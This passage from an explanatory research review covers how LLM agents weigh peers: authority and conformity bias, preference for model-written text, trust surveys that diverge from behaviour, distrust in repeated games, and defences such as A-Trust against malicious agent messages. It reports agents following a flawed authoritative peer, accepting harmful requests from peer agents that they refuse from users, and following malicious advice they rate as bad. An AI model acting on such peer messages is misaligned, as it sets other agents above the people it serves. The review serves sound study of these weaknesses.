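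Joswin and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from a model's internal activity when it had no hint. On questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to about 5 per cent after a late layer, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the right answer, but the classifiers were trained only on questions without hints, so they might miss an answer that the model had stored in a different form.

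Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help. In one case Gemma correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high.

Agents can also adopt an error because the agent that made it is presented as an authority. In one test in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, five agents handled a clinical case in sequence, and one recommended a flawed plan. The final decision followed that plan in none of ten runs without a note about the agent's experience, but in all ten runs with the note, even though the note warned that authorities can be wrong. *Belief in Authority* (2026) suggests that in debates, agents with authoritative roles hold their positions while the others gradually shift towards them, even if the authority's arguments are no better. Confidence can have a similar effect. *Grounded but Not Immune*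 (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models also give way to confident challengers.

Newer and larger models resist some of this pressure. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found a weaker authority bias in GPT-5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama than in small models. GPT-6 Luna also usually kept its answers when users wrongly challenged them. But *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no link between capability and conformity among eight models. They followed a stated norm 80 to 88 per cent of the time, whether it came from a few colleagues' casual remarks or an order from executives. Unlike the medical models, which gave rank too much weight, these gave it too little.

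### AI-written text and copies of the same model

Language models tend to prefer text that a language model wrote. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36 per cent of the time. A purchasing agent with this preference would favour a supplier whose listing a model had written over a rival that sold identical goods but had a human-written listing.

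One explanation is that models give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. If so, a model should rate other models' prose about as highly as its own, and Żatuchin found roughly that. Models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment would probably have detected a gap of 5 points, but not one of 2. All five models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question bears on its business.

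Other research that Żatuchin reviews did find that models favour their own family by about 3 to 12 points. Individual models vary widely. Of 20 judges comparing answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own and nine marked them down. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are right, which isn't bias.

AI judges seem to prefer the style of AI text, but labels showing who wrote it can reverse that preference. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), AI judges rated unlabelled AI stories above human ones, while people rated the human stories higher. But when evaluators in *The human-authorship halo* (2025) saw who had supposedly written a passage, 13 models favoured the "human" label by 34 points, and people favoured it by 14 points.

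Current models don't share one bias about labels. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Argon. Sonnet scored one text 0.77 higher when the label named a rival company's model, while Argon scored another text 0.28 lower with such a label. Only 19 per cent of Sonnet's label bias persisted from text to text, compared with 57 per cent for Sol and 62 per cent for Argon. A firm therefore can't correct Sonnet's scores by subtracting a fixed amount, and removing the labels is safer.

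Agents have also accepted harmful requests from peer agents that they refused when users made them. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a general tendency of models to treat all incoming messages alike, without assessing their reliability. That explanation is too simple, since ranks and group labels clearly change how models treat a message, though both are often poor evidence of reliability.

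### What agents say about whom they trust

An obvious way to look for misplaced trust is to ask the agent. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested whether the answers match what agents do. They paired copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 and tried to make one copy trust the other in three ways:

- The two copies had a short, friendly conversation.
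- The researchers inserted a prewritten friendly conversation.
- The first copy's instructions described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration.

They then measured trust with an 18-question survey designed for human couples, investment games with budgets from $10 to $100,000, and attempts at persuasion in which the second copy argued against the first copy's usual answer to a disputed question. The argument was identical each time, so any difference in its success came from what came before it.

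All three methods made the models easier to persuade, but their effects on the other measures varied. After a friendly conversation, DeepSeek became much easier to persuade and invested less when the stakes were high, yet its survey answers barely changed. Across versions of the three methods, the correlations between survey answers and behaviour ranged from weak to strongly negative. Where the correlation was negative, the versions that most raised the trust models stated tended to least raise the trust shown in their behaviour. In the version published in July 2026, Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models about their trust may be misleading.

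The researchers compared each method with no earlier conversation, so some of the effect on persuasion might come from having any conversation first, friendly or not. The correlations are also across ways of building trust, not across counterparts, so they don't show that an agent would rank Alder, Birch and Cedar in the wrong order.

Asking an agent whom it trusts can show how it interprets a record. The best models in the tests by Zhou and colleagues nearly always named the reliable peer. The agent may also cite a fact that someone can check. But its answer can't show how much it will rely on a counterpart. The models that Robinson and colleagues tested rated malicious advice as bad when asked, yet followed it when they hadn't been asked to rate it. To measure reliance, the retailer could plant twenty wrong merges in Alder's file and count how many the purchasing agent accepts.

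### Too much suspicion

Distrusting a reliable agent is as much an error as trusting an unreliable one, but it is harder to notice because an agent that rejects an honest bidder never sees what it lost. The same error leads agents to test and check others more than the evidence justifies.

A long memory can make agents less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In each game, the players did best overall by cooperating, but each could gain in the short run by letting the others down. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more past rounds, while in the other ten it stayed at 95 per cent or higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds, but 21 per cent when it saw eighty. In a game about trust,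 Gemma 3 12B's cooperation fell from 51 to 10 per cent, and its earnings fell by 40 per cent.

With a long history, a model can still see an old defection, and the retaliation it caused, many rounds later. With longer histories, words about betrayal and risk remained about as common in the models' reasoning, but cooperative words became rarer, by 57 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. Liu and colleagues infer that the models considered future gains less rather than becoming more fearful. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented cooperation, the models cooperated much more, so the history's content, not its length, caused the decline in cooperation.

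Some of this distrust had a basis, because the partners had defected. But both sides lost by continuing to punish each other. A purchasing agent can keep a supplier's failures on record and still ask what it would gain from working with the supplier again. It shouldn't delete the failures, because that would also hide a supplier that cheats.

Agents can trust too little and too much in the same market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied GPT-5.1 agents buying services from experts who knew more about what the customer needed. The agents were much less successful than people at establishing cooperation. In one-off dealings, too few customers took part, though many of the offers would have lost them money on average. In repeated dealings, prices fell and customers returned, but the customers focused mainly on price and tolerated widespread fraud by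 the experts.

Safeguards can also shut out honest newcomers. *Anduin* (2026) describes a reputation system that resists fake identities by building each buyer's ratings from customers who have used the same providers as the buyer. A new provider has no rating until one of those customers tries it. Suppose newcomers charge $100 less than established firms, and one in ten botches the job, which costs the buyer $500. Hiring a newcomer then saves $50 on average. If every agent waits for a rating, no newcomer gets one and no buyer gets the saving.

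### What the remedies achieve

Most remedies for too much trust also make agents reject some good information. The table lists gains and losses measured in different experiments, so it doesn't rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | Models yielded to a wrong majority 6.7% of the time, down from 13.3% | Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation fell from 100% to 6.9% in the game where reasoning hurt it most |
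| Scoring messages by attention | Caught 77–90% of malicious messages | Flagged 7–10% of messages when there was no attack |
| Judging peers' histories separately | Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy among deceptive peers rose from 87.8% to 98.9% | Accuracy can fall sharply when the trusted peer is wrong |

**Attention-based scoring.** In June 2025, He et al. proposed A-Trust, which measures how strongly a separate model attends to a message. Six simple classifiers use these measurements to estimate how likely the message is to be false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system blocks any message that scores above a threshold. Asking a model to rate messages on the same six qualities caught only 50 to 68 per cent of the malicious ones.

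A-Trust reduced the damage from attacks but didn't remove it. In one network of four agents, an attack that inserted errors raised the error rate on physics questions from 39.6 to 74.5 per cent, and A-Trust lowered it to 49.1. Without any attack, A-Trust raised error rates by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the increase as less than 2 points. False alarms would also outnumber correct detections where attacks are rare. For example, if 10 messages in 1,000 are malicious and the system catches 85 per cent of them while flagging 8 per cent of the rest, about nine in ten flagged messages are honest.

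A second rule removed any agent with more than 80 per cent of its recent messages flagged. It caught every malicious agent and no honest ones, but those attackers misbehaved constantly. Birch sends many honest messages and one false bill, so the rule would not remove it. The system also used a web search to settle doubtful facts, but a search would not show how many hours Birch worked.

**Learning from histories.** The method of Zhou and colleagues helps most when some peers are deceptive. When all the peers were trying to answer correctly, it raised the accuracy of both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on MMLU-Pro by about one percentage point, or one question out of 90. Those models could already answer most of the questions that the best peer could, so they had less to gain from a good peer than small models did.

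Training can also reduce excessive suspicion. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples, all from one game, of reasoning about long-term benefits. When the model could see eighty rounds, its cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 points. In three of them it cooperated almost every time, which is ideal when playing a copy of itself but might let a dishonest agent exploit it.

**Separating the judge from the actor.** A separate judge helps only if it doesn't see whatever causes the bias. The systems built by Robinson and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues both meet this condition. Robinson and colleagues' system reversed most of the harm from malicious advice, but it also lost much of the benefit of helpful advice. Assigning the job to another agent is not enough, since *Grounded but Not Immune* found confirmation bias even in judges that can check evidence for themselves.

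Soffer and colleagues recommend that agents form their own judgments before seeing their peers' answers, and that they give evidence about the task more weight than claimed credentials. The purchasing agent could first check a disputed merge on its own, then read the other agents' reasons without their names, models or titles, and only then look up how often each had been right about similar merges. The researchers didn't test this procedure, and it takes more effort than a vote, so the agent should save it for merges where a mistake would be expensive.
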